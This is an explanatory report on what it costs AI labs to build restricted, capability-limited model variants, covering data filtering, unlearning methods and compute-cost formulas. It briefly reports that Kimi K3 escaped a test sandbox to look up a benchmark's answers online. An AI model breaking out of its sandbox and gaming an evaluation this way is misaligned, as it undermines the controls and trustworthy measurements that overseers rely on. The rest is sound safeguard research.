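# The Cost of Building and Maintaining Restricted Versions of Frontier AI Models

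## What a restricted model lineage is, and how its cost is counted

A restricted variant of an AI model is a version that either lacks some capability of the developer's main model or is prevented by safeguards from using it. Developers build restricted variants because many capabilities are dual-use, meaning they can be used for good or harm. For example, someone who understands software flaws can patch a company's systems or break into them. A restricted lineage is a series of these variants that a developer maintains across model generations, with each new variant replacing the last.

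Suppose a lab wants an AI assistant for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers intend. The assistant has to write code, design experiments and run them on the lab's own machines, but the lab would prefer that it be unable to attack computer networks. The lab's flagship, its main unrestricted model, can attack networks and could also do the research. The lab takes on the extra expense of a separate assistant for safety, because a model with wide access to internal systems can do less harm if it is bad at hacking. As a recent precedent for this worry, Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, had escaped a test sandbox that August to find a benchmark's answers online.

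Developers more often cite misuse by outsiders. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a post by Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives the example of a vetted biosecurity laboratory that needs help with advanced virology, while other users should get a version without that capability. The costs are much the same under either motive, because the developer has to produce and maintain a second version.

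### Variants and capability profiles

A lab can restrict a model by putting guards around it or by changing what it is able to do. Anthropic used guards in June 2026, when it launched one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and route them to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. For Mythos 5, Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity guards and limited access to a small group of defenders. It also planned a version for biologists that would lift the biology guards but keep the cybersecurity ones. All three versions share the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, so none needed a separate training run, and Fable and Mythos sell at the same price. But the weights still contain the hacking skill, so anyone who stole them or got past the classifiers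 would have access to it.

Moonshot changed the model itself. In October 2026 it was about to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro for anyone to download, and classifiers are little use for such a model because users who run it themselves can leave them out. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the training material and kept general coding. On Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, a version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81.0%, and the older Kimi K3 33.3%. The new training had therefore raised the score by about 57 points, and removing the data reduced that gain by only about a sixth, so K3.1 Pro is a restricted variant only in a weak sense. Anthropic had tried a similar approach with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. The Decoder reported that the company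 experimented with reducing certain cyber capabilities during training.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) defines a variant's capability profile as the set of capabilities it is meant to have. Roland and colleagues number the kinds of training data from 1 to N. Number 1 is the core data that every variant gets, such as ordinary web text and code. Each of the others teaches one sensitive capability. Suppose virology is 2, cybersecurity is 3 and nuclear physics is 4. The flagship's profile is then {1, 2, 3, 4} and the research assistant's is {1, 2, 4}. The assistant's retain set, meaning the sensitive data for the capabilities it should keep, is virology and nuclear physics, and its forget set is cybersecurity. Three sensitive domains allow eight profiles, and the four that Roland and colleagues study allow sixteen. A lab is unlikely to want all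 sixteen, but with the simplest method, filtering the data and training again, it pays for a separate run for each profile it wants.

A capability can also be hidden rather than absent. To check for this, Roland and colleagues use an elicitation test, in which they train each variant a little further on 512 text sequences from the forget set, about half a million tokens (words or pieces of words), and measure how much of the capability returns. The test models an attacker with limited resources. The researchers expect that with much more data or compute, even a model trained on filtered data would recover some of the missing capability.

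### The stages of training

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on general text. Annealing, which some developers call mid-training, is a shorter stage on selected high-quality data. Post-training comes last and teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools and reason. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The final training run means the pretraining and post-training that produced the released model, excluding earlier experiments.

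How much of this a lab must repeat for a second version depends on when the two versions diverge. If they differ from the start of pretraining, the lab repeats everything. Moonshot seems to have repeated much less. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, with substantially more post-training compute. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, adds that Moonshot traced the growth in hacking skill to security material in the mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning, and cut both. By this account, the restricted version and the comparison version trained without those cuts share K3's pretraining, so Moonshot did not have to pretrain twice. The shared pretraining may also partly explain why so much of the hacking skill remained.

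The cost of the second version is unknown because, as Maier notes, Moonshot's announcement contains no information on compute. Any estimate has to start from general formulas.

### From tokens to FLOP to dollars

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb for language models is

C = 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D the number of tokens it trains on. The six comes from two steps. To process a token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, or four. The rule ignores some smaller operations. Some models, Kimi K3 among them, use only part of their parameters on any one token, and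 for these P counts the active part alone. Roland and colleagues rely on the same proportionality, tokens times active parameters, to give the methods they compare equal budgets.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses a second formula to convert FLOP into money. Denain and Wu write for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development.

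Cost = C ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the chip's theoretical maximum, 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for the Nvidia H800 they assume. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed a job reaches. They put it at 0.15 to 0.35 for pretraining, and the price at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

For a model with 100 billion active parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, the rule of thumb gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At a utilisation of 0.25, one chip performs about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in an hour, so the run takes about 10 million chip-hours and costs about $20 million at $2 an hour. Across the full ranges for price and utilisation, the cost runs from $11 million to $51 million, nearly a fivefold spread even though the model's size is known exactly. The cost ratio between two models that a lab trains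 on the same chips is much steadier, because price and utilisation largely cancel, so costs in this field often appear as multiples of a baseline run.

The cancellation fails when one model has had more reinforcement learning than the other. During that stage, the chips spend much of their time generating the model's attempts at tasks, which uses little of their capacity. Denain and Wu put utilisation during reinforcement learning at 0.05 to 0.20 in their main text and at 0.01 to 0.10 in their appendix. At 0.10, each FLOP costs two and a half times as much as at 0.25. A variant that can reuse the flagship's pretraining but needs its own reinforcement learning is therefore more expensive than its FLOP count suggests.

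The experimental evidence comes from much smaller training runs. Roland and colleagues trained models of 800 million parameters on about 16 billion tokens. Under the assumptions above, such a run takes 87 chip-hours and costs about $175, roughly a hundred-thousandth the cost of the $20 million model.

### What a second model adds to the bill

The final training run is only part of what a model costs to develop. Before it, a developer pays for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, and models that it never releases. The cost of a variant can therefore be counted as an average or a marginal cost. The average cost is total research spending divided by the number of models that result. A lab deciding whether to build one more variant needs the marginal cost, which is what that variant adds to spending that would have happened anyway.

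The gap between the two depends on the share of the bill that goes to final runs, which companies rarely disclose. Epoch had estimated that share for OpenAI's spending in 2024. MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, then went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish what they spent on research compute. Denain and Wu took those totals and used the dollar formula to estimate the cost of the final runs. They drew utilisation and price at random 50,000 times to see how much the estimate could vary. They matched each spending period with the models released one quarter later, because a company pays for compute some months before the model appears. The last column below multiplies their shares by the totals.

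| Company | Spending period | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs | Final runs in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | Oct 2024 to Sept 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

The sample includes only three companies, and the error bars are wide. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo family lowers the share to 12.2%, but that is too low because the total still includes the experiments behind Hailuo. Z.ai's total covers only the compute it bought from other firms. The periods covered are also old for this industry. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure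 at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023, and the split between experiments and final runs may have changed as budgets grew.

These are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP would probably differ, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, with more waiting, failed jobs and debugging. If OpenAI's experiments reached half the utilisation of its final runs, the 9.6% of spending that went to final runs would have bought about 17.5% of the FLOP. The share of spending is still the right one for a budget, since the lab pays for a chip by the hour whether the chip is busy or idle.

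If a lab with OpenAI's 2024 proportions has a research compute bill of 100, then 10 goes to final runs and 90 to everything else. If it repeats every final run of the year in a restricted form and reuses all its experiments, the bill rises to 110. The restricted set has a marginal cost of 10, but the average cost per set of models is 55, so quoting the average would overstate the cost of the restriction more than fivefold. With MiniMax's proportions, the bill would rise to about 123.

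Full reuse is the favourable case. The architecture, learning rates, training code and most of the data recipe carry over to the variant, but some questions are new, such as how strictly to filter and whether ordinary programming suffers when the hacking material is removed. If these took a tenth as much experimentation as the original models did, they would add another 9 and bring the marginal cost to 19, still far from a doubling. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier should be able to learn from the leaders what works and so spend less on experiments. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits this idea but Z.ai's share does not, so the data are inconclusive. A lab building a restricted variant of its own flagship is better placed than any such follower because it has the complete recipe.

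The percentages exclude staff wages and the cost of serving the second model. Even a tenth would be about half a billion dollars for OpenAI in 2024. Roland and colleagues call a separate run for each profile prohibitively costly at frontier scale.

### Compute ratio: pricing a loss of capability

A restricted variant may also perform slightly worse at tasks it was supposed to keep doing well. Spending on chips doesn't reflect this loss, so a lab needs some way to weigh it against the other costs. Roland and colleagues express it in compute. They compare the variant with a baseline, an ordinary model trained on all the data, and find the point in the baseline's training when it performed as well as the finished variant does. The compute used by that point, as a share of the baseline's full training compute, is the variant's compute ratio.

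Performance here means loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token in text that it did not train on. Lower is better. During the baseline's training, Roland and colleagues measure its loss about a hundred times on each kind of data and fit a curve through the points:

L(s) = A × (s + s₀)^(−α)

Here s is the number of training steps so far, and A, s₀ and α are constants that the fit determines. Solving for s gives the step at which the baseline had any particular loss ℓ:

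s = (A ÷ ℓ)^(1/α) − s₀

The compute ratio is this number for the variant's final loss, divided by the same number for the baseline's final loss.

A toy curve makes it concrete. Let the baseline train for 100,000 steps and finish with a loss of 2.00, and let α be 0.1 and s₀ zero. Its history then looks like this:

| Baseline's training step | Loss | Compute ratio of a variant with this loss |
|---|---|---|
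| 10,000 | 2.52 | 0.10 |
| 50,000 | 2.14 | 0.50 |
| 90,000 | 2.02 | 0.90 |
| 100,000 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

For simplicity, this example assumes that the same curve holds for general text and hacking text. A variant with a loss of 2.02 on general text and 2.52 on hacking text has compute ratios of 0.9 and 0.1. The lab wants the first ratio to be as close to 1 as possible and the second to be as low as possible. If the baseline cost $20 million, the variant handles general text about as well as an unrestricted model that cost $18 million, so the restriction has cost the lab $2 million worth of training. To make up the difference, the lab would have to train the variant for about 11% longer, provided that it improves along the same curve. The $2 million corresponds to a gap in loss of only 1%, because small improvements late in training are expensive.

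The ratio can exceed 1 if a variant does better than the baseline on some kind of data. On the forget set it stays above zero in practice, because general text teaches a model a little about every domain. The ratio has two limits as a measure of cost. First, Roland and colleagues compute it at a fixed model size, whereas a lab with more money would normally enlarge the model as well, so the dollar equivalents are rough. Second, it is based on prediction loss, which is only a proxy for skill. Moonshot's drop from 90.5% to 81.0% was on real hacking tasks, and nobody can convert it into a compute ratio without the loss curves. Nor does a compute ratio of 0.1 on hacking text show how many working exploits the variant could still write.

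### One-off, per-variant and per-generation costs

These costs fall due at different times. A one-off cost comes once in the life of a lineage: the lab builds a tool that finds hacking material in its training data, say, or writes the code for a new training method. Per-variant costs come with each variant that the lab builds, and include any training of its own, its tests and the machines that serve it. Per-generation costs come whenever a new flagship replaces the old one, however many variants there are. The lab has to sort the new training data, for example, and make its tests harder to match a stronger model. Write F for the one-off cost, v for the cost per variant and g for the cost per generation. Keeping V variants over G generations then costs

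F + G × (g + V × v)

With F at $10 million, g at $2 million and v at $5 million, one variant over three generations costs $31 million and two variants cost $46 million. The lab pays F once in either case, but the second variant raises the number of times it pays v from three to six. An expensive tool that lowers v can therefore be worth buying for a lab that plans to maintain several restricted models, but not for a lab that wants one for a single year. Gradient routing is such a tool. It concentrates each sensitive capability in parameters that the lab can later delete, so a single pretraining run serves every profile and v no longer includes pretraining.

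## Training a second model on filtered data

The most direct way to keep a capability out of a model is to remove the text that teaches it and train from scratch on the rest. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes this method and its cost in detail. The researchers, from EleutherAI (a nonprofit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, some on ordinary data and some on data without material about biological threats. As a proxy for dangerous knowledge, they used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on topics such as dual-use virology. Its questions relate to bioweapons but are harmless in themselves.

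### How the filter works

The data consisted of about 410 million web documents for pretraining and another 89 million for annealing, too many to run each one through a large model. O'Brien and colleagues used a keyword search, which takes little compute, to pick out suspicious documents and a small language model to check them.

To build the keyword list, the researchers started with papers that the WMDP team had already sorted into threat-related biology (24,453 papers) and general biology (66,360). They gave 15,231 of the threat-related papers to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and told it to extract scientific terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. In a second round, the model checked that each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. The researchers then dropped terms too common in general biology. The final list has 6,178 terms, including "filoviruses" and "viral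 evolution" but also "bioinformatics".

A program searches every document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two go straight into the training set, as 91.58% of the pretraining documents did. This step needs only CPUs.

The remaining documents go to ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the researchers trained to recognise threat-related text. Its 198,184 training examples included the sorted papers, about 60,000 web documents labelled by Llama 3.3 70B, and versions of the papers that a smaller Llama model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. The rewriting was necessary because nearly all the sorted papers were scientific articles, while the same knowledge can appear on the web in many other forms. The classifier scores each flagged document, and the filter removes those above a threshold. A threshold of 0.0105 removed about 5% of the annealing documents, and a threshold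 of 0.5 removed only 2%.

A lab can also skip the classifier and drop every flagged document. O'Brien and colleagues call this their strong filter, and it removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of annealing documents. Their weak filter does the same in pretraining but uses the classifier in annealing. To replace the lost text, they repeated a small part of the remaining data. With the weak filter, they also added flagged documents that the classifier had approved to the annealing data, which kept the amount of science about the same. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, 500 billion in pretraining and 50 billion in annealing.

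### What the filter costs

The most expensive version uses the classifier in both stages of training. Its costs in FLOP were as follows.

| Step | FLOP | Share of one training run |
|---|---|---|
| Distilling judgments from Llama 3.3 70B | 4.45 × 10¹⁹ | 0.14% |
| Generating synthetic data with Llama 3.3 70B | 1.33 × 10²⁰ | 0.42% |
| Training ModernBERT | 6.08 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02% |
| Filtering the pretraining data | 6.92 × 10¹⁹ | 0.22% |
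| Filtering the annealing data | 7.77 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02% |
| Total for the filter | 2.62 × 10²⁰ | 0.83% |
| One training run | 3.14 × 10²² | 100% |

The weak filter uses only 1.92 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.61% of the compute for a training run, because the keyword search needs no GPU computation. For training, O'Brien and colleagues measured 8.32 FLOP per parameter per token instead of the 6 given by the usual rule of thumb, mainly because they saved memory by calculating some intermediate results twice.

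About two thirds of the filter's FLOP went into making examples for the classifier. The filtering itself took only a quarter of one percent of a training run. A simple ratio explains why it is so cheap. A classifier with p parameters uses about 2 × p FLOP to read a token, while a model with P parameters uses about 6 × P to train on it. If the classifier reads the whole corpus, its share of the training compute is

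p ÷ (3 × P)

A classifier as large as the model would add a third to the training cost if it processed all the data. ModernBERT-Large has 395 million parameters, so it would add about 2%. The actual increase is smaller because the keyword search means the classifier doesn't have to process most of the data.

Filtering looks more demanding when measured in GPU-hours. O'Brien and colleagues report that it took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or 2,880 GPU-hours, while one training run took about 15,632. Filtering therefore used about 18% as many GPU-hours as a training run, some 22 times the share that the FLOP figures suggest. The paper does not make this comparison or explain the gap. Even if every step in the table had fit into that day and a half, the chips would have run at less than 3% of their peak speed, compared with 56% in training. They may have spent much of the time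 waiting for the keyword search, or the small classifier may have kept them only partly busy.

Labs pay for chips by the hour, so 18% is the more realistic figure for a model of this size. At $2 an hour, the filter would cost about $5,800 and the training run $31,000. The share falls for larger models, because filtering compute depends on the number of tokens, while training compute also grows with model size. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, as in the earlier example, costs about $20 million. If filtering were as slow per token as it was for the small model, it would take about 79,000 chip-hours and cost $160,000, or 0.8% of the cost of training.

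### One filtered model or two models

These small percentages apply to a developer that trains only the filtered model and is content to do without the capability. A lab that also wants an unrestricted flagship has to train twice, and the filtered model needs as many tokens as the other. With the figures from O'Brien and colleagues, the totals are:

| What the lab trains | FLOP | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
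| One unfiltered model | 3.14 × 10²² | 15,632 |
| One filtered model | 3.17 × 10²² | 18,512 |
| Both | 6.31 × 10²² | 34,144 |

Training the $20 million model only on data filtered to remove a capability adds about $160,000 to its cost. Keeping versions with and without the capability adds a little over $20 million. Better filters would reduce this extra cost only slightly, because the second training run accounts for more than 99% of it.

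Experiments add to both budgets. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a $476,000 compute contract. The models they released took four pretraining runs and eight annealing runs, about 68,000 GPU-hours in total. Even at $3 per GPU-hour, those runs would cost about $205,000, less than half the contract. The rest may have paid for pilot runs and unreleased models, but the actual hourly price is unknown.

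The eight annealing runs suggest that a lab might save compute by reusing pretraining. Several models share the same pretraining and differ only in the last 50 billion tokens, so each extra one took about an eleventh of the compute of a full run. However, every filtered model in the comparison had filtered pretraining as well, so the results do not show whether a lab could filter only the annealing data.

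No comparable figures exist for frontier models. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a co-author, told Fortune (2025) that public research of this kind is rare because it is expensive and slow. Biderman said AI companies have the resources but reveal little about their pretraining. OpenAI has disclosed that it used its existing filters to remove biosecurity material from the pretraining data for an open-weight model.

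### What the second run buys

Filtering removed much of the targeted knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues first discarded the WMDP-Bio questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the rest, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered models between 34% and 37%, where guessing gives 25%. In a second version of the test, the model saw each option separately, and the one it rated most likely counted as its answer. The unfiltered model scored 36% on this version, and the filtered models scored between 24% and 27%, about chance. There was no sign of a general loss, as the filtered models averaged between 55.5% and 57.9% on four tests of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with 56.1% for the unfiltered model.

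The main advantage over cheaper methods is that the removal is hard to reverse. The researchers attacked their own models by training them further on the threat-related papers. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Those 300 million tokens are roughly 600 times as much text as Roland and colleagues use in their elicitation test. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly weakened the added safeguards but left the filtered models' threat knowledge unchanged. A lab that needs to post-train its restricted variant therefore has less reason to worry about restoring the capability by accident.

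The attack took only 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that an attacker who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computing time, since WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000. This argument is weaker for hacking, because much of the instructional material is public.

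Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it receives while it is working. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions about biological threats from the abstracts of scientific papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract that contained the answer. A restricted assistant with a search tool could look up much of what the filter removed, so the lab has to control the assistant's sources as well as its training data. O'Brien and colleagues note that a company could also keep dual-use documents in a database that only trusted users can access. One filtered model could then serve everyone, and the lab would not need a second training run. But a non-expert could easily have answered the test questions with the abstract at hand, and an expert's skill in virology or hacking is harder to supply in a prompt.

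### The cost of labels and mistakes

O'Brien and colleagues could build on papers that other researchers had sorted at considerable expense. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, had no such collection for *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, which aimed to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write answers to harmful and harmless questions, then used these as labelled examples to compare several ways of detecting harmful text, from a simple classifier based on word pairs to a large model given written instructions.

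Claude 3.5 Sonnet with instructions did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how much of the harmful text a classifier catches with how much of the text it flags is harmful. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run over the whole corpus, so the researchers used a much smaller model they had trained for the task, which scored 0.94.

Chen and colleagues also tried the small classifier together with the large one, and the result was worse. Models trained on the doubly filtered data had slightly more knowledge of weapons than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic examples on which the large classifier had tested well. They discovered the problem only because they had pretrained pairs of models, one with the filter and one without. A lab therefore can't rely on a classifier's test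 score, and the cost of developing a filter has to include some pretraining runs.

The chosen filter lowered accuracy on weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on harmless tests. Guessing would score 25%, so about two thirds of the measurable weapons knowledge remained. Stricter settings removed more but also harmed performance, mainly in ordinary chemistry and biology, the fields closest to the material targeted for removal.

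False alarms remove harmless documents from the training data. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, the keyword search caught 98% of threat-related documents in a test set, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were threat-related. Even the filter with the classifier removed a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, an article on a basketball tournament cut short by Covid, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. O'Brien and colleagues think that most of the documents it removed from StackExchange, a collection of question-and-answer sites, were harmless. The strong filter removed about 35 million documents from the pretraining data. A lab that is already using all the good text it can find has to replace the lost documents or train on the remaining text more often.

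### Filtering single tokens

If an article on growing vegetables indoors mentions salmonella in one sentence, a filter that works on whole documents must either keep that sentence or discard the article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter only the offending tokens. They either let the model read these tokens without training it to predict them, or replace them with a placeholder so the model never sees them. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, with medicine as the forget set and biology as the neighbouring field they wanted to keep.

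Labelling single tokens by hand would be very expensive, so they automated it. They took a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features people can describe, and selected 600 features related to medicine. Tokens that strongly activated at least two of these features counted as medical, as did neighbouring tokens that activated them more weakly. This method requires running a 9-billion-parameter model, which takes too much compute to label a whole corpus, so they labelled 8.2 million tokens and trained a small classifier on them. The classifier has two networks of 224 million parameters each, one reading forwards and one backwards. It reached an F1 score of 0.89 on web text, compared with 0.81 for ModernBERT-Large. By the ratio p ÷ (3 × P), where p is the classifier's parameter count and P is that of the model being trained, running the classifier over every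 token would take about 8% of the training compute of a 1.8-billion-parameter model, but only 0.15% for a 100-billion-parameter model.

Rathi and Radford's measure of the effect is similar to the compute ratio, but it compares models of different sizes instead of points within one training run. For their largest model, replacing medical tokens left it no better at predicting medical text than an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they filtered whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. On two medical exams the filtered models scored close to chance. They did slightly worse in biology with token filtering, and no worse in other subjects.

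The effect of both kinds of filtering grew with model size. If this trend continues, filtering would have a larger effect on frontier models than it had in these small experiments. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend might reverse, because very capable models could learn a skill from the few examples the filter misses.

When the researchers flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much weaker. A lab with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text and training a larger model on the rest, saving on labels but spending more on compute. However, stricter filtering also lowered performance in all areas. Labs can also save by labelling whole sentences or documents, since classifiers trained on these coarser labels were only slightly worse at picking out tokens. Gradient routing might need fewer labels still, since in principle the model learns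 to sort unlabelled text for itself.

Filtering can also make later training harder. A model without medical knowledge should still decline medical questions instead of inventing answers. After refusal training, the token-filtered model declined these questions twice as often as an unfiltered one and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, so a lab that filters documents may have to spend more on post-training.

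A lab might avoid most of the second run by training the restricted model first and then turning a copy of it into the flagship. Rathi and Radford found that filtering has most of its effect early in training, and they conclude that a developer could put the removed material back fairly efficiently. If the extra training took a tenth as many tokens as the original run, the second version of the $20 million model would cost $2 million. That tenth is an assumption, and nobody has shown that a frontier model trained this way would end up as good as one that had seen the material from the start. If restoring the material is cheap, someone who stole the restricted model could also attempt it, although the developer has the advantage of already having the removed text, sorted and ready to use.

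### What an alignment researcher's assistant would lose

A filter against hacking should remove instructions for breaking into systems, but the same documents often explain how to patch a flaw or isolate a program so that it can't do damage. In the biological experiments, filtering made models worse at related sciences. The field closest to hacking is programming, so a hacking filter could weaken a skill that an assistant for alignment research uses constantly. Anthropic cautions that some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

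Some researchers also want to filter out text about AI itself. Chen and colleagues suggest removing research papers that describe how AI systems could deceive their developers or sabotage their work. Rathi and Radford mention material on alignment and evaluation, such as honeypots, which are tests that give a model a chance to misbehave when it seems to be unobserved. Most users would never notice the loss, but these papers are the literature of this assistant's field. The lab could put the relevant papers in the prompt, since filtered models can use what they read there, but it would then pay for the extra tokens on every task and give the model the information the filter was supposed to withhold.

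The loss of general skill would probably cost little compared with the second training run. If filtering lowered the compute ratio on code to 0.95, the loss on a $20 million model would be worth $1 million. However, more compute would not necessarily repair the loss, because a model can't learn about access permissions by training longer on text that omits them.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot filtered hacking-related data out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a production model, but only in the stages after pretraining. This avoided a second pretraining run, the largest cost of a second model, but the filtering had a much smaller effect than in experiments that filtered pretraining data.

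According to Maier, the test behind Moonshot's figures gives the model the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. The model then has three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing, with the usual protections switched on. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%.

The shared pretraining is one possible reason for the small effect, since Kimi K3 already had some skill at hacking. In a test by the British and American government institutes for AI testing, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, according to NIST, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Moonshot also kept its general coding tasks, and practice in finding ordinary bugs probably helps a model find exploitable ones. Writing an exploit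 depends at least partly on general skill, whereas O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best against precise facts that appear in only a few documents. Moonshot's comparison cannot separate these explanations, because both versions had the same pretraining and the same general coding tasks.

The released model remained good at ordinary programming. Moonshot AI reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. On the company's own test of long coding projects, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2%, up from 55.95% for Kimi K3. These results compare K3.1 Pro with other models, so they do not measure how much the cuts reduced its programming skill.

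To measure how filtering affected hacking ability, Moonshot had to train a version on the unfiltered data. If that version went through the full mid-training and reinforcement learning, the company paid for those stages twice and now has an unrestricted model as well as the restricted one. If training stopped earlier, the company paid less, but the two models' scores are harder to compare.

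## Removing capabilities from a finished model by unlearning

A lab that already has a flagship model can remove one capability from a copy of it by training the copy a little further. This is called unlearning, and it avoids a second pretraining run. Unlearning needs a retain set as well as the forget set, and here the retain set can be any text that the variant should still handle normally. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, built their forget set for hacking from GitHub documents. They had a language model rate passages from 0 to 10 for detailed offensive hacking content and kept those that scored at least 9.

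### How RMU and MaxEnt work

Li and colleagues also introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It disturbs the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, give the loss that RMU minimises, averaged over many texts:

‖h(x_F) − c × u‖² + α × ‖h(x_R) − h₀(x_R)‖²

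Here x_F is a text from the forget set and x_R is a text from the retain set. At one chosen layer, h is the activation of the copy being trained and h₀ is the activation of the unmodified original. The vector u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far to push the activations along u, and α is the weight of the retain term.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 50, so the target is (30, 40). A hacking text with an activation of (3, −4) contributes 27² + 44², or 2,665, to the loss. If an ordinary text's activation drifts from (2, 5) to (2.1, 4.8), the second term is only 0.05 before weighting, which is why α is often in the thousands. Training eventually gives all hacking texts nearly the same meaningless activation. Dang and colleagues show that the model's next-token predictions then become less confident and its answers become wrong or nonsensical.

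MaxEnt, short for maximising entropy, works on the output instead. For each token, a model assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, and MaxEnt makes these probabilities as equal as possible on forget data. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, proposed it because the usual alternative, training the model to predict the forget set badly, leaves its behaviour there unpredictable. With a retain term added, the loss is

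KL(p(x_F), uniform) + α × KL(p(x_R), p₀(x_R))

KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they match. The copy's predictions are p and the original's are p₀. The first term equals log V − H(p), where V is the size of the vocabulary and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With a vocabulary of four tokens, this term is 1.22 for a confident prediction of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, and zero for four equal probabilities.

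Without a retain term, a useless model can get a perfect forget score under either method by producing the same activation for every text or equal probabilities for every token. Training tends in that direction because the same weights handle hacking and ordinary code. According to *BLADE* (2026), plain entropy maximisation also keeps adjusting predictions that are already almost uniform, which disturbs shared parts of the model for no benefit. Its remedy is to stop training on a token once the entropy reaches a set fraction of the maximum.

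### The training itself costs almost nothing

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) applied both methods to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. Training ran for 90 steps, each on 40 sequences of 256 tokens, for a total of about 0.92 million tokens. Google had pretrained the model on 2 trillion tokens, so unlearning took about one two-millionth of the pretraining compute. The share is closer to one millionth if the 40 sequences exclude the retain data and the compute for running the original model for comparison is counted.

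The same researchers used about 0.82 million tokens for MaxEnt on a 100-million-parameter model, so the number of tokens need not grow much with model size. At the price per token of the $20 million model from the earlier examples, a million tokens cost $1.33. Even a thousand times as much text would cost about $1,300, compared with $160,000 to filter that model's data and $20 million to retrain it.

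Memory is a bigger constraint than computation, because the chips have to hold both the original model and the copy. Li and colleagues reduced the memory needed by calculating the loss at a single layer and updating only that layer and the two before it, which let them apply unlearning to a 34-billion-parameter model.

### Searching for settings and testing the result

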